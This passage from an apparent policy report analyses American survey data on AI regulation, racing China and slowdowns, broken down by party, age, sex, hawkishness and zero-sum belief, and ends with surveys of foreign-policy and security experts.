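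Majorities still favoured regulation in polls that offered a middle answer or presented counterarguments. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said too little, 26% about right and 8% too much. CISSM (2025), the University of Maryland's centre for security studies, reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five of the domestic AI regulations it asked about.

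Support for a pause is more sensitive to wording. YouGov found 58% to 61% support for the six-month pause proposed in 2023 when its polls mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* recounts that Rethink Priorities wrote "some" technology leaders instead and found 51%. The two organisations used different samples, so the number of signatories may not explain the whole gap. But a majority that can shrink to 51% after such a small edit is weak evidence that the public demands a pause.

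Opinion on international rules is the least settled. American respondents in the conjoint experiment showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, consistent with the 51% to 49% split in the May 2026 Fox poll. Across all seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found stronger support for international rules on AI in warfare than on AI in workplaces or policing. Americans may make a similar distinction, since majorities of both parties supported a treaty on autonomous weapons in the Maryland survey. If so, an agreement with China would get more support in a poll question that mentioned weapons than in one that mentioned AI in general.

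## Differences by party, age and sex

Republicans and Democrats mostly agree about how to keep AI safe, but disagree about how much it matters to be ahead of other countries. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. (Both figures include independents who lean towards the party.) Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to rate competition with countries like China as highly important in the AP-NORC poll that September. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties gave a high rating to keeping AI under human control.

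The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* breaks down its June 2026 survey of likely voters by party. The table lists some of those results alongside others from Pew, AP-NORC and Fox News's May 2026 poll, with the widest gaps first.

| Position | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center | 34% | 54% | 20 |
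| Coordinate AI regulation with other countries, not act alone | Balara | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, not no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Formal safety review, not light-touch oversight | AI Policy Institute | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Export controls on AI for China and other adversaries | AI Policy Institute | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Balara | 83% | 77% | 6 |
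| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Required safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute | 72% | 72% | 0 |

The AI Policy Institute's sample has 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error for a gap between the parties is about 10 points, so the gaps of 5 points or less may be due to chance, and the gap on export controls barely exceeds the margin. Pew and AP-NORC had larger samples, and their 20-point gaps are far too wide to be due to chance.

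Republicans and Democrats therefore differ more on rivalry than on specific safeguards. The widest gap in the table, though, is on pace, with sizeable gaps on a temporary ban and light-touch oversight. All three concern how far to hold the industry back. A Republican can support an off switch without weakening American leadership, but a slower pace might weaken it. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were also more likely to stress economic growth and Democrats environmental harm, which gives each side another reason to disagree about speed.

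The party gap disappears or reverses on some questions about rivalry. When the AI Policy Institute asked which goal should come first, 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies over giving developers the freedom to innovate. In Napolitan News Service's March 2026 poll, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought lax regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead. That 6-point difference is within the margin of error for a sample of 1,000, but the poll provides no evidence that Republicans are more willing to give up rules to stay ahead of China. However, Swartz reports that in Change Research's poll a month later, Republicans were clearly more opposed to regulation than Democrats.

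### The split among Trump's voters

Republicans also disagree with each other. Politico's *Poll* (May 2026) separates supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from his other voters. Of the other Trump voters, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China develops faster. MAGA voters are split, with 42% for safety and 42% for developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

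Few Trump voters want an unregulated AI industry. 13% told Politico that the government should leave AI to the market, while about three quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to work out.

MAGA supporters are less willing to pause AI development while Congress works on regulations. In a CNBC survey quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI during that time, and 27% favoured a pause. But only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of where they live.

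### Comparing the age gap with the party gap

Age seems to matter even more than party in the Pew survey. Here are the shares who called American leadership in AI extremely or very important:

| Age | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 26% | 37% | 51% | 56% |

The gap between the oldest and youngest groups is 30 points, and the gap between the parties is 20. This comparison makes age differences look larger relative to party differences, because Republicans and Democrats together make up most of the population, while the age gap compares only the oldest and youngest groups and leaves out everyone from 30 to 64.

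A fairer comparison divides adults into two large groups by age as well. The 18–29 band spans 12 years and the 30–49 band spans 20, so the share for everyone under 50 is roughly

(12 × 26 + 20 × 37) / 32 ≈ 33%.

The two older age groups are about the same size, so averaging their shares (51% and 56%) gives roughly 54% for everyone aged 50 and over. The age gap is then 21 points, almost exactly the size of the party gap.

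Older Americans lean more Republican, so the age gap might explain part of the party gap, or the reverse. But if 55% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats are 50 or over, the 21-point age gap would account for only 2 points of the party gap (10% of 21), and age and party would be mostly separate influences. If their effects add up, about 63% of Republicans aged 50 and over would call leadership extremely or very important, compared with about 25% of Democrats under 50.

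Younger people's views of China may explain part of the age gap. In the 2026 Reagan Institute Summer Survey of 1,555 people, worry rose steeply with age on almost all of 11 concerns related to China (Yang 2026, *New US political divide emerges*). This difference is partly new. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*, 38% of Generation Z (the youngest adults) and the same share of baby boomers favoured friendly cooperation with China in 2024. A year later, 59% of Generation Z and 48% of baby boomers did.

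Age also divides people on safety, though party mostly doesn't. In Fox's May poll, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public before innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30, according to Balara. The AI Policy Institute found wider gaps. Among voters aged 65 and over, 83% favoured requiring safety tests before release and 4% were against, compared with 46% and 32% of voters under 35.

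Careless answers may explain some of the age gap in the institute's polls. People who click at random pull the results for any popular proposal towards an even split, so if younger volunteers on its web panels do this more often, they will look less supportive of such proposals than they are. Fox's random sample still showed a 22-point difference, so the age gap is probably real but smaller than the institute's figures suggest.

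People under 30 are more concerned about the speed of AI development than people 60 or older, according to Fortune's account of the AP-NORC poll. Yet they are less likely to want government safety rules and less interested in beating China. Many of them may doubt that government rules would help, but none of these pollsters asked. Older Americans want both a lead over China and safety rules, so a trade-off between the two should be hardest for them.

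### Men, women and "not sure"

Half of men and 36% of women told Pew that American leadership in AI is extremely or very important. Men were also more likely than women to think the United States is ahead of China (18% versus 7%).

Much of the apparent difference between men and women on policy comes from women choosing "not sure" more often. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 70% of men and 59% of women supported export controls on AI, but 13% of men and 25% of women were unsure. Among those with an opinion, support was 80% for men and 79% for women. Some gaps remain after leaving out the unsure. When the choice was between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 26% of men and 10% of women chose no regulation. Women were also almost twice as likely to describe themselves as mostly concerned about AI's risks (44% compared with 23%). Pew's gap on leadership is harder to attribute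 to uncertainty, because 25% of women called it not too or not at all important, compared with 18% of men.

### Do voters follow their leaders?

Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and Republicans may value leadership in AI because he does. Many political scientists think voters often take their positions from politicians they already support. If this happens with AI, Republicans would probably move towards Trump's positions after he takes them, and Democrats would probably move away or follow their own leaders.

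Some changes since 2024 fit this account. According to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar change in the Axios Harris Poll, which ranks companies by reputation. Supporters of the two parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but Republicans' views have since improved and Democrats' have become much worse. The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, taken when Joe Biden was president, also found that equal shares of the two parties preferred a careful approach over racing.

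Timing alone can't show that leaders caused these changes. Democrats may have turned against AI companies because the companies' bosses grew close to Trump, without any prompting from Democratic politicians. Other things also changed after 2024, including what AI could do.

Republicans have also disagreed with Trump on important points. In September 2026 he objected to slowing AI development because China would gain an advantage, yet later that month 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. His approach to China is a better test of whether Republicans follow him, because he changed it. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports a Chicago Council survey from July 2026, two months after Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing and turned towards engagement. In that survey, 63% of MAGA Republicans, who should be the most likely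 to follow him, still wanted to limit the growth of China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation.

A survey experiment in September 2023 tested the effect of the messenger. Two political scientists randomly assigned 3,335 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans to four groups. One group read nothing. The other three read the same warning, adapted from real intelligence assessments, but it was attributed to the Biden administration in one group, the Trump administration in another and nonpartisan experts in the third. They read that the risk of conflict with China was at its highest since the end of the Cold War, and that China was building a military to offset American superiority, stealing information and subsidising its companies.

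Participants wrote down their thoughts about the warning, then rated four policies on a five-point scale: higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. All 24 estimated effects, one for each combination of policy, party and the three messengers, were positive. Democrats became more assertive after a warning from Trump's administration, as did Republicans after a warning from Biden's.

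To see whether the parties moved apart, the researchers subtracted the effect on Republicans from the effect on Democrats. Republicans started out more assertive on military spending, scientific exchange and trade, so a negative difference on these would mean a wider party gap. Only one of the 12 differences was statistically significant, and it was positive. Biden's warning raised Democrats' support for limiting scientific exchange by 0.24 points more than Republicans', which narrowed the gap. The largest apparent widening came from Trump's warning, which raised Democrats' support for military spending by 0.20 points less than Republicans'. The margin of error is about 0.24 points, so the experiment can't rule out that Trump's name widened the gap somewhat.

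These results count against the strong version of the idea that voters follow leaders, which holds that people accept or reject a claim according to who makes it. The warning shifted opinion in both parties, and its source made little difference. If arguments about AI work similarly, a warning that China is pulling ahead should increase support for racing China among both Democrats and Republicans, even if it comes from Trump.

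The experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when leaders disagree. All three versions carried the same message, at a time when both parties' leaders described China as a threat. Participants never saw a Republican argue for racing and a Democrat argue for restraint, and none of the four policies concerned AI. One short text also can't reproduce the effect of hearing the same message for years from a trusted politician.

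Voters may have few party positions to follow on AI safety, which may be why the partisan gaps on safeguards are so small. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done about the same, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party better equipped. The gaps could grow if one party made opposition to AI rules part of its identity.

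### Do the parties already differ on China?

The gap on leadership may also exist because Republicans view China more negatively and apply that view to AI. Kafura reports that in July 2026 Republicans gave China an average of 31 on a scale from 0 (very negative feelings) to 100 (very positive), while Democrats gave it 45. Both parties had warmed since 2024, when Republicans averaged 20 and Democrats 29, but Democrats had warmed more. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2025 that Republicans still favoured limiting China's rise, while Democrats and independents had moved towards cooperation. The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (January 2026) put the gap in feelings at 16 points, the largest in half a century.

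The partisan difference in views of China is big enough to matter, but it probably can't account for the whole 20-point gap on AI leadership. In the Chicago Council's 2026 survey, 61% of Republicans identified as MAGA supporters. Combining MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans, about 54% of the party wanted to limit China's power, compared with about 30% of Democrats, a difference of 24 points. For views of China to produce the entire gap on leadership, people who want to limit China would have to be 83 points (20 / 0.24) more likely to call leadership extremely or very important than people who want to cooperate. Hardly any two attitudes are that closely related. If the difference were 40 points, which would still be large, views of China would explain about half of the gap.

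The parties' disagreement about international AI rules seems to have even less to do with China. In Fox's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently, though the question didn't mention China. The AI Policy Institute's question about shared safety standards did name China as an adversary, but the gap was only 6 points, with 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favour. A general Republican preference for acting alone would fit both results, especially as the institute's question referred to coordinating with allies.

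Democrats also seem to worry more that the contest will do damage. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from a survey in February and March 2026, 48% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on relations between the United States and China over the next 10 years. Only about one in twenty in either party expected a positive effect. People who expect AI to harm relations with China have a reason to care less about winning, even if they dislike the Chinese government as much as Republicans do.

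## Hawkish and zero-sum outlooks as predictors

Two broader outlooks, which people often confuse with party affiliation, could shape opinion on AI. Hawkishness is a preference for strength and confrontation over accommodation in dealing with rival states. Zero-sum belief, the view that one side's gain is another's loss, can extend beyond AI to trade, incomes or immigration.

A person can be hawkish without having a zero-sum outlook, or the reverse. A general may think that trade with China makes both countries richer and still want a bigger navy, while a laid-off factory worker may think that every Chinese gain is an American loss but oppose a military confrontation.

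### Measuring hawkishness

Political scientists usually measure hawkishness by asking people how far they agree with several statements. In *Taking Foreign Policy Personally*, Rathbun, Kertzer and colleagues (2016) put ten statements to a nationally representative sample of 1,200 American adults in January 2011. Four measured hawkishness, which they call "militant internationalism", for example that the United States must show resolve to stop others taking advantage of it. Four measured "cooperative internationalism", for example "The United States needs to cooperate more with the United Nations". Two measured isolationism, the wish to stay out of other countries' affairs.

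The answers fell into three separate groups, so cooperation isn't simply the opposite of hawkishness. Someone who wants a stronger army and a stronger United Nations scores high on both. This may be why Americans' views on military AI and on cooperating with China were almost unrelated in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey.

Hawks and doves also disagree about how rivals react. Rathbun and colleagues explain that hawks think signs of weakness invite attack, while doves think displays of strength frighten the other side and can leave both worse off. In AI policy, a hawk would tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which the rival takes advantage of restraint, while a dove would tend to see a trust dilemma, in which the rival may return it.

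More recent surveys use similar statements. For Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, respondents rated these four from 1 to 7:

- war is sometimes necessary to protect their country's interests;
- their country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics;
- it should do everything it can, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states;
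- military force is never justified (agreement lowers the score).

None of the four mentions China or AI, which is an advantage because a scale that mentioned either would partly measure the opinions it is supposed to predict.

A single question is cheaper to field, but its wording can change the result. In March 2026 YouGov asked 1,107 adults whether the United States should use military force frequently or rarely. For a random half, the question labeled the two positions "hawk" and "dove".

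| Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Use force frequently | 21% | 5% |
| The same, with the word "hawk" | 44% | 6% |
| Use force rarely | 19% | 69% |
| The same, with the word "dove" | 9% | 67% |

The word "hawk" doubled the share of Republicans who chose the hawkish answer but hardly affected Democrats. The effect was also large among men who described themselves as completely masculine. Answers to questions that use such labels therefore seem to reflect identity as well as opinions about force.

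The labels make hawkishness look like a better explanation of the 20-point party gap on AI leadership than it is. If hawks score 1, doves 0 and everyone else 0.5, the two parties' averages are 0.33 apart without the labels and 0.48 apart with them. For hawkishness to account for the whole gap, hawks would have to be about 61 points (20 / 0.33) more likely than doves to call leadership extremely or very important without the labels, but only 42 points (20 / 0.48) with them.

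The Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* instead defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation, and finds that it is related to disliking the other country but distinct from it. In the trust dilemma, this kind of hawk thinks the rival is unlikely to cooperate, however much or little they dislike that country.

*Hawks Become Us*, which draws on five surveys in countries including the United States and China, suggests that people become more hawkish when they feel that their own state is the stronger one. If that holds for AI, telling Americans that China is ahead could make them more worried but less hawkish.

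### What the zero-sum index measures

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, measured zero-sum belief among about 20,400 US residents. They surveyed them online in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- if one ethnic group becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of the others;
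- if people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens;
- if one country makes more money from international trade, the other generally makes less;
- if one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of the others.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest (correlations of 0.29 to 0.57). The researchers combined the answers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation among respondents, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. The four weights are similar (0.40 to 0.55), so a plain average gives almost the same index. On a plain average, someone neutral about all four statements scores 0.5, and someone who agrees with all four, but not strongly, scores 0.75.

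All four statements are worded in the zero-sum direction, so agreement bias could raise the scores. But the main results held when Chinoy and colleagues tested other wordings.

On average, older people score lower on zero-sum thinking, and White people score lower than Black and Hispanic people. People with household incomes under $25,000 score higher than richer people. People whose families rose in income over the generations are less zero-sum, as are immigrants and their descendants. People with enslaved ancestors are more zero-sum, which makes sense because slavery enriched one group at another's expense. In data from 72 countries, people who lived through faster economic growth in their first 20 years are less zero-sum.

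People with zero-sum beliefs are more likely to support taxing the rich and affirmative action, which are mostly Democratic positions, but also restricting immigration, a mostly Republican one. They want to correct what they see as a harm, through redistribution if they think the rich gain at the expense of the poor, or through immigration limits if they think immigrants gain at the expense of citizens.

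People may also think it is fair for a group that got rich by making others poorer to have less. Zero-sum belief predicts support for redistribution more strongly among households earning over $100,000, who would pay for it, than among the poorest, which suggests that self-interest doesn't fully explain the link.

The table shows how much each policy view, also on a scale from 0 to 1, differs between the lowest and highest possible zero-sum scores, holding party, income and education constant. In the last column, the index leaves out the statement closest to the policy, such as the one about income classes when the policy is redistribution.

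| Policy view | Group | Full index | Without the closest statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for redistribution | Income under $25,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Support for redistribution | Income over $100,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Awareness of racial discrimination | White respondents | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Opposition to immigration | No recent immigrant ancestors | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The estimates shrink by a third to two thirds in the last column but stay positive. So part of the link comes from questions that ask nearly the same thing, and part seems to reflect a general outlook. Party is still the stronger predictor of support for redistribution. A one-standard-deviation difference in partisanship goes with 0.50 standard deviations more or less support, while moving from one end of the zero-sum scale to the other goes with a difference of 0.6 to 0.9.

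Democrats are somewhat more zero-sum than Republicans on average. They score higher on the statements about ethnic groups, income and trade, while Republicans score higher on the one about citizenship. Both parties include people at every level of the index. The most zero-sum quarter of Democrats were disproportionately likely to vote for Trump, and Chinoy and colleagues suggest that his zero-sum rhetoric, including his talk of China against the United States, appealed to them.

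The same reasoning gives conflicting predictions about AI. People who think Chinese companies gain at Americans' expense should want to hold China back, but people who think AI companies get rich at their workers' expense should want to hold American AI companies back as well. Respondents agreed with the income statement more than with any other. A general zero-sum outlook could therefore strongly affect people's views on AI and still have no overall relationship with support for racing.

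The index doesn't measure the separate wish to gain more than the other country. Schweinberger (2022) attributes tension over US-China trade to this wish. Parallel experiments in both countries supported the idea that worry about unequal gains makes people in the declining power more critical of economic cooperation than people in the rising one.

### How views of China have changed

Americans have recently warmed towards China after a record low. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that their average rating of China on a 0 to 100 scale rose from 24 in August 2024 to 35 in October 2025. Over the year to July 2025, the share who preferred friendly cooperation to limiting China's power rose from 40% to 53%, the first majority since 2019. Democrats moved most, from 47% to 66%, while Republicans stayed near a third. The Council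 suggests that higher prices from tariffs and distrust of Trump's handling of China pushed Democrats and independents towards engagement.

The earlier agreement may have been weaker than it looked. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, surveyed the public and foreign-policy experts in December 2022 and found only weak evidence of a shared view of China as a threat.

Technology is a partial exception to the warming. In July 2025, 68% still wanted to ban American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, and 58% called keeping the technological edge a very important goal. Support for the sales ban among Democrats fell from 78% to 56% in a year, but 57% of Democrats rated the technological edge as very important, compared with 68% of Republicans. That gap is smaller than on most questions about China. Many Democrats seem to have become friendlier to China without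 losing interest in staying ahead in technology.

*Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports a similar combination in a May 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a think tank that advises Democrats. More voters saw China as a competitor than as an enemy, an ally or a trade partner. 69% wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align, rather than trying to stop it at every turn, more than double the share who said "something similar" in 2023.

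Such a large change is somewhat suspect because the shares calling China an ally or a trade partner rose by only 3 and 4 points over the same period. The phrase "something similar" suggests that the question had changed. Few people would want to stop a country "at every turn", so the 69% probably also includes voters who are fairly confrontational. The poll is better evidence that voters reject total opposition to China than that they trust the country.

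People seem to worry more about specific harms than about China's rank. Voters' biggest worries about relations with China were cyberattacks and economic dependence. In the Carnegie Endowment's late 2025 poll, most Americans valued their country's power, but few expected their own lives to get much worse if China overtook it.

### China hawks who want a deal

American Compass (2026) measured hawkishness towards China in its May survey of 1,000 people. It classed respondents as "China hawks" if they called China a rival or an adversary, wanted to keep Chinese companies from investing in the United States, and opposed sales of AI chips to China. These respondents made up 39% of the sample.

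None of these answers involves military force, so a China hawk in this sense may only want to protect American factories. That helps explain why 39% qualified as hawks, while only 14% told YouGov, in a question that left out the labels, that the country should use force frequently.

The survey then asked whether Trump, at his meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing days later, should seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation or take a hard line that would further separate the two economies.

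| Confrontational answers | Share of sample | Seek a deal | Take a hard line | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| One | 20% | 76% | 2% | 22% |
| Two | 29% | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Three (China hawks) | 39% | 55% | 24% | 21% |

The score predicts who wants a hard line. China hawks were 39% of respondents, and 24% of them chose a hard line, which accounts for about 9 of the 12 percentage points it received overall. But more than twice as many hawks wanted a deal. This result is more credible because it goes against the argument of American Compass, which favours separating the two economies.

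The question may have made a deal too attractive, though. "Deal" and "cooperation" sound better than "hard line", and the question didn't say what the United States would give up. Republican hawks may also have wanted Trump's trip to succeed. Hawks who would welcome Chinese orders for soybeans might not accept inspectors in American data centres, so the 55% doesn't measure support for an AI safety agreement.

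The survey also asked how much Chinese progress on AI worried people in six respects. American Compass subtracted the share who were less concerned from the share who were more concerned. Among baby boomers, this net score was 76 or higher for hacking, surveillance, superintelligence and military uses, but 54 for manufacturing, which suggests that losing business to China was not their main worry. Gen Z was much less worried, and its highest score was 38.

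The published results break down answers about the "AI race" by party and generation but not by hawk score. Comparing answers by hawk score would be partly circular, because opposition to selling AI chips is one of the three answers used to classify someone as a hawk.

### Which links to AI anyone has measured

No published study appears to have estimated how hawkishness, zero-sum belief and party each relate to views on the AI rivalry while holding the other two constant. The closest is a January 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers averaged the ratings and estimated how strongly each of several attitudes predicted the average,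 holding age, gender, education and the other attitudes constant.

| Attitude | Change in support per point on the 1–7 scale |
|---|---|
| Sees AI as beneficial | +0.45 |
| Hawkishness | +0.17 |
| Sees AI as risky | +0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 |
| Objects to machines making life-and-death decisions | −0.01 |
| Trusts the major powers | −0.02 |

A person who scores 6 on the hawkishness scale would therefore rate military AI about 0.7 points higher than an otherwise similar person who scores 2 (4 × 0.17). A four-point difference in how beneficial they think AI is would add 1.8 points. The margin of error on both estimates is only 0.02 per point, so hawkishness clearly predicts these ratings, but less strongly than the belief that AI is beneficial.

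Trust in China made no clear difference to support for military AI in any of the nine countries. This is some evidence against the idea that Americans back it because of feelings about China in particular. Also unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think their own military can't go without a technology that is dangerous. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for racing as well as for restraint.

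The study doesn't measure party or zero-sum belief, so its figure for hawkishness may partly reflect party. Another limitation is that supporting military uses of AI is different from wanting to beat China or opposing a slowdown. For example, a person could approve of AI that analyses satellite images and still want a treaty.

Evidence on zero-sum belief is thinner. Chinoy and colleagues found that more zero-sum people are also more likely to support spending on national defence, but they offer no explanation and asked nothing about AI. Everything else is inference from the kinds of people who hold each view:

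| Group | Hawkishness | Zero-sum belief | Importance of leading in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Republicans | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| People with less education | No clear pattern | Higher | Lower |

The third row relies on RAND's finding that people with at most a high school diploma rated American leadership in AI as less important than others did. In all three rows, the groups that care most about leading are less zero-sum, and in two they are also more hawkish. Hawkishness is therefore a better candidate than zero-sum thinking for explaining why some groups care more.

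But a difference between parties can run opposite to the pattern within each party. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans hold zero-sum beliefs. Suppose also that 40% of zero-sum Democrats call leadership extremely or very important, compared with 25% of other Democrats, and that the shares among Republicans are 63% and 48%. The party totals would then be 34% and 54%, which match Pew Research Center's findings. Zero-sum belief would raise interest in leading within both parties, even though the more zero-sum party cares less about it.

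### A regression that would separate them

A survey could untangle these outlooks by measuring all of them in the same people and estimating an equation like this:

support = *a* + *b*₁ × hawkishness + *b*₂ × zero-sum belief + *b*₃ × party + *b*₄ × perceived AI risk + *b*₅ × trust that China would comply + demographics

Each *b* is the change in support associated with one outlook when the others are held constant. If the party coefficient fell to nearly zero once hawkishness was added, hawkishness would explain most of the party gap. If the coefficient barely changed, something else about party, such as partisans following their leaders, would have to explain the gap.

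The researchers would need to estimate the equation separately for attitudes toward American leadership's importance, a unilateral slowdown and a conditional one, because the outlooks should affect each differently. Zero-sum belief should reduce support for a conditional slowdown, since two countries in a strictly zero-sum contest cannot both gain from slowing down. Many hawks would oppose a unilateral slowdown but might accept a conditional one with strict inspections.

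The choice of survey questions matters as much as the equation. The survey should measure hawkishness with statements about using force that don't mention China or chips and don't use the labels "hawk" or "dove". It should measure zero-sum belief with several statements, because single questions are poor substitutes. Chinoy and colleagues also asked people to place themselves between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone", and the answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with their four-statement index. A general outlook may not carry over to AI, so the survey also needs the paired questions about how a Chinese advance would affect each country.

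The sample wouldn't have to be unusually large. For 2,000 respondents, if hawkishness correlates at 0.4 with the other predictors and the equation explains a fifth of the variation, the margin of error on its standardised coefficient is

1.96 × √(0.8 / (2,000 × (1 − 0.4²))) ≈ 0.04.

Weighting might raise that to 0.06, which is still small enough to detect a modest effect. American Compass could run a partial version now, because it has each respondent's party, opinion of China and answer on the AI race. It would have to drop the chip question from its hawk score, and it has no measure of zero-sum belief.

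Even a complete version would show only which outlooks go together. People might become more hawkish after reading about Chinese AI, rather than worry about Chinese AI because they are already hawkish. Measuring outlooks months before asking the same people about AI would make the first explanation less likely and keep questions about war and rivalry from influencing the answers about AI.

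## Surveys of policymakers and foreign-policy professionals

Officials, legislators and foreign-policy experts have far more influence on AI policy than the average voter, but pollsters have asked them much less about it. No one appears to have published a survey asking American legislators, congressional staff or national security officials whether Chinese AI progress harms the United States, or whether they would back a slowdown. Two think tanks asked experts related questions in 2026. Researchers have also measured what elites think of China in general, and whether they feel free to express those views.

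### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, emailed a questionnaire to its members and those of a network of similar institutes abroad between 30 April and 16 June 2026. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Among those who described themselves, 84% lived in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and 12%, about 28 people, worked for a national government. The results reflect the views of well-informed people around policymakers more than those of policymakers themselves.

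Respondents moved two sliders to predict the world of 2035. One showed how many actors could build the most advanced AI, from two or three to dozens. The other ran from all major countries following common, enforced rules to each country running its own competing framework.

More than 80% of CFR's respondents expected international rules to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. On a scale where 100 means fully coherent, the median answer was 29. CFR asked what respondents thought would happen, so an expert who wants a treaty with China and one who opposes it could both answer 29.

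The experts split over how many actors will be able to build advanced AI, with 54% expecting dozens, 46% expecting only a few, and hardly anyone choosing the middle. A slowdown agreed between Washington and Beijing could cover most of the world's capacity if only two or three actors can build the most advanced systems. If dozens can, the two governments would be slowing themselves while others caught up. About half of these experts therefore have a reason, apart from any distrust of China, to doubt a two-country slowdown.

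Older respondents were much less likely to expect AI to stay in a few hands (32% of those aged 65 and over, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49). CFR's respondents are old on average, but giving the three main age groups equal weight would raise the overall figure only from 46% to 49%.

CFR also asked how seven events would change these predictions if they happened within three years. Over 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought it would make little difference. An accident would presumably do this by convincing governments that racing is worse than they had thought, which in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma lowers the trust each side needs before it cooperates. About as many respondents thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, but this is less interesting because a treaty is almost coherent governance in itself.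 Fifty-three percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance.

CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* asked respondents to suppose that a binding multilateral framework exists by 2035 and to say what most likely drove it. The most common answer was an agreement between the United States and China. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call this a dim prospect. Because the question presupposes a framework, the answers don't show whether respondents expect or want one.

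They do show what kind of agreement experts think could lead to one. Fewer people chose another option on the list, "The United States and close partners." If CFR's respondents are right, the AI Policy Institute's question to voters about shared standards among allies measured support for the less promising route.

Respondents to the CFR survey could predict American or Chinese dominance in 2035, but CFR did not ask whether either would be good or bad for Americans, so the survey did not measure zero-sum beliefs.

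### How much risk security professionals would accept to keep the lead

A second 2026 survey comes closer to posing a trade-off between safety and leadership. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. According to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 47% of respondents had worked for the Defense Department, 36% for the State Department, 33% for the Executive Office of the President and 17% in or for Congress. Some had worked in several of these.

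Forty percent of respondents estimated at least a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Respondents also stated how much risk they would accept, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes as the threshold for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% estimated the risk at or above their own threshold.

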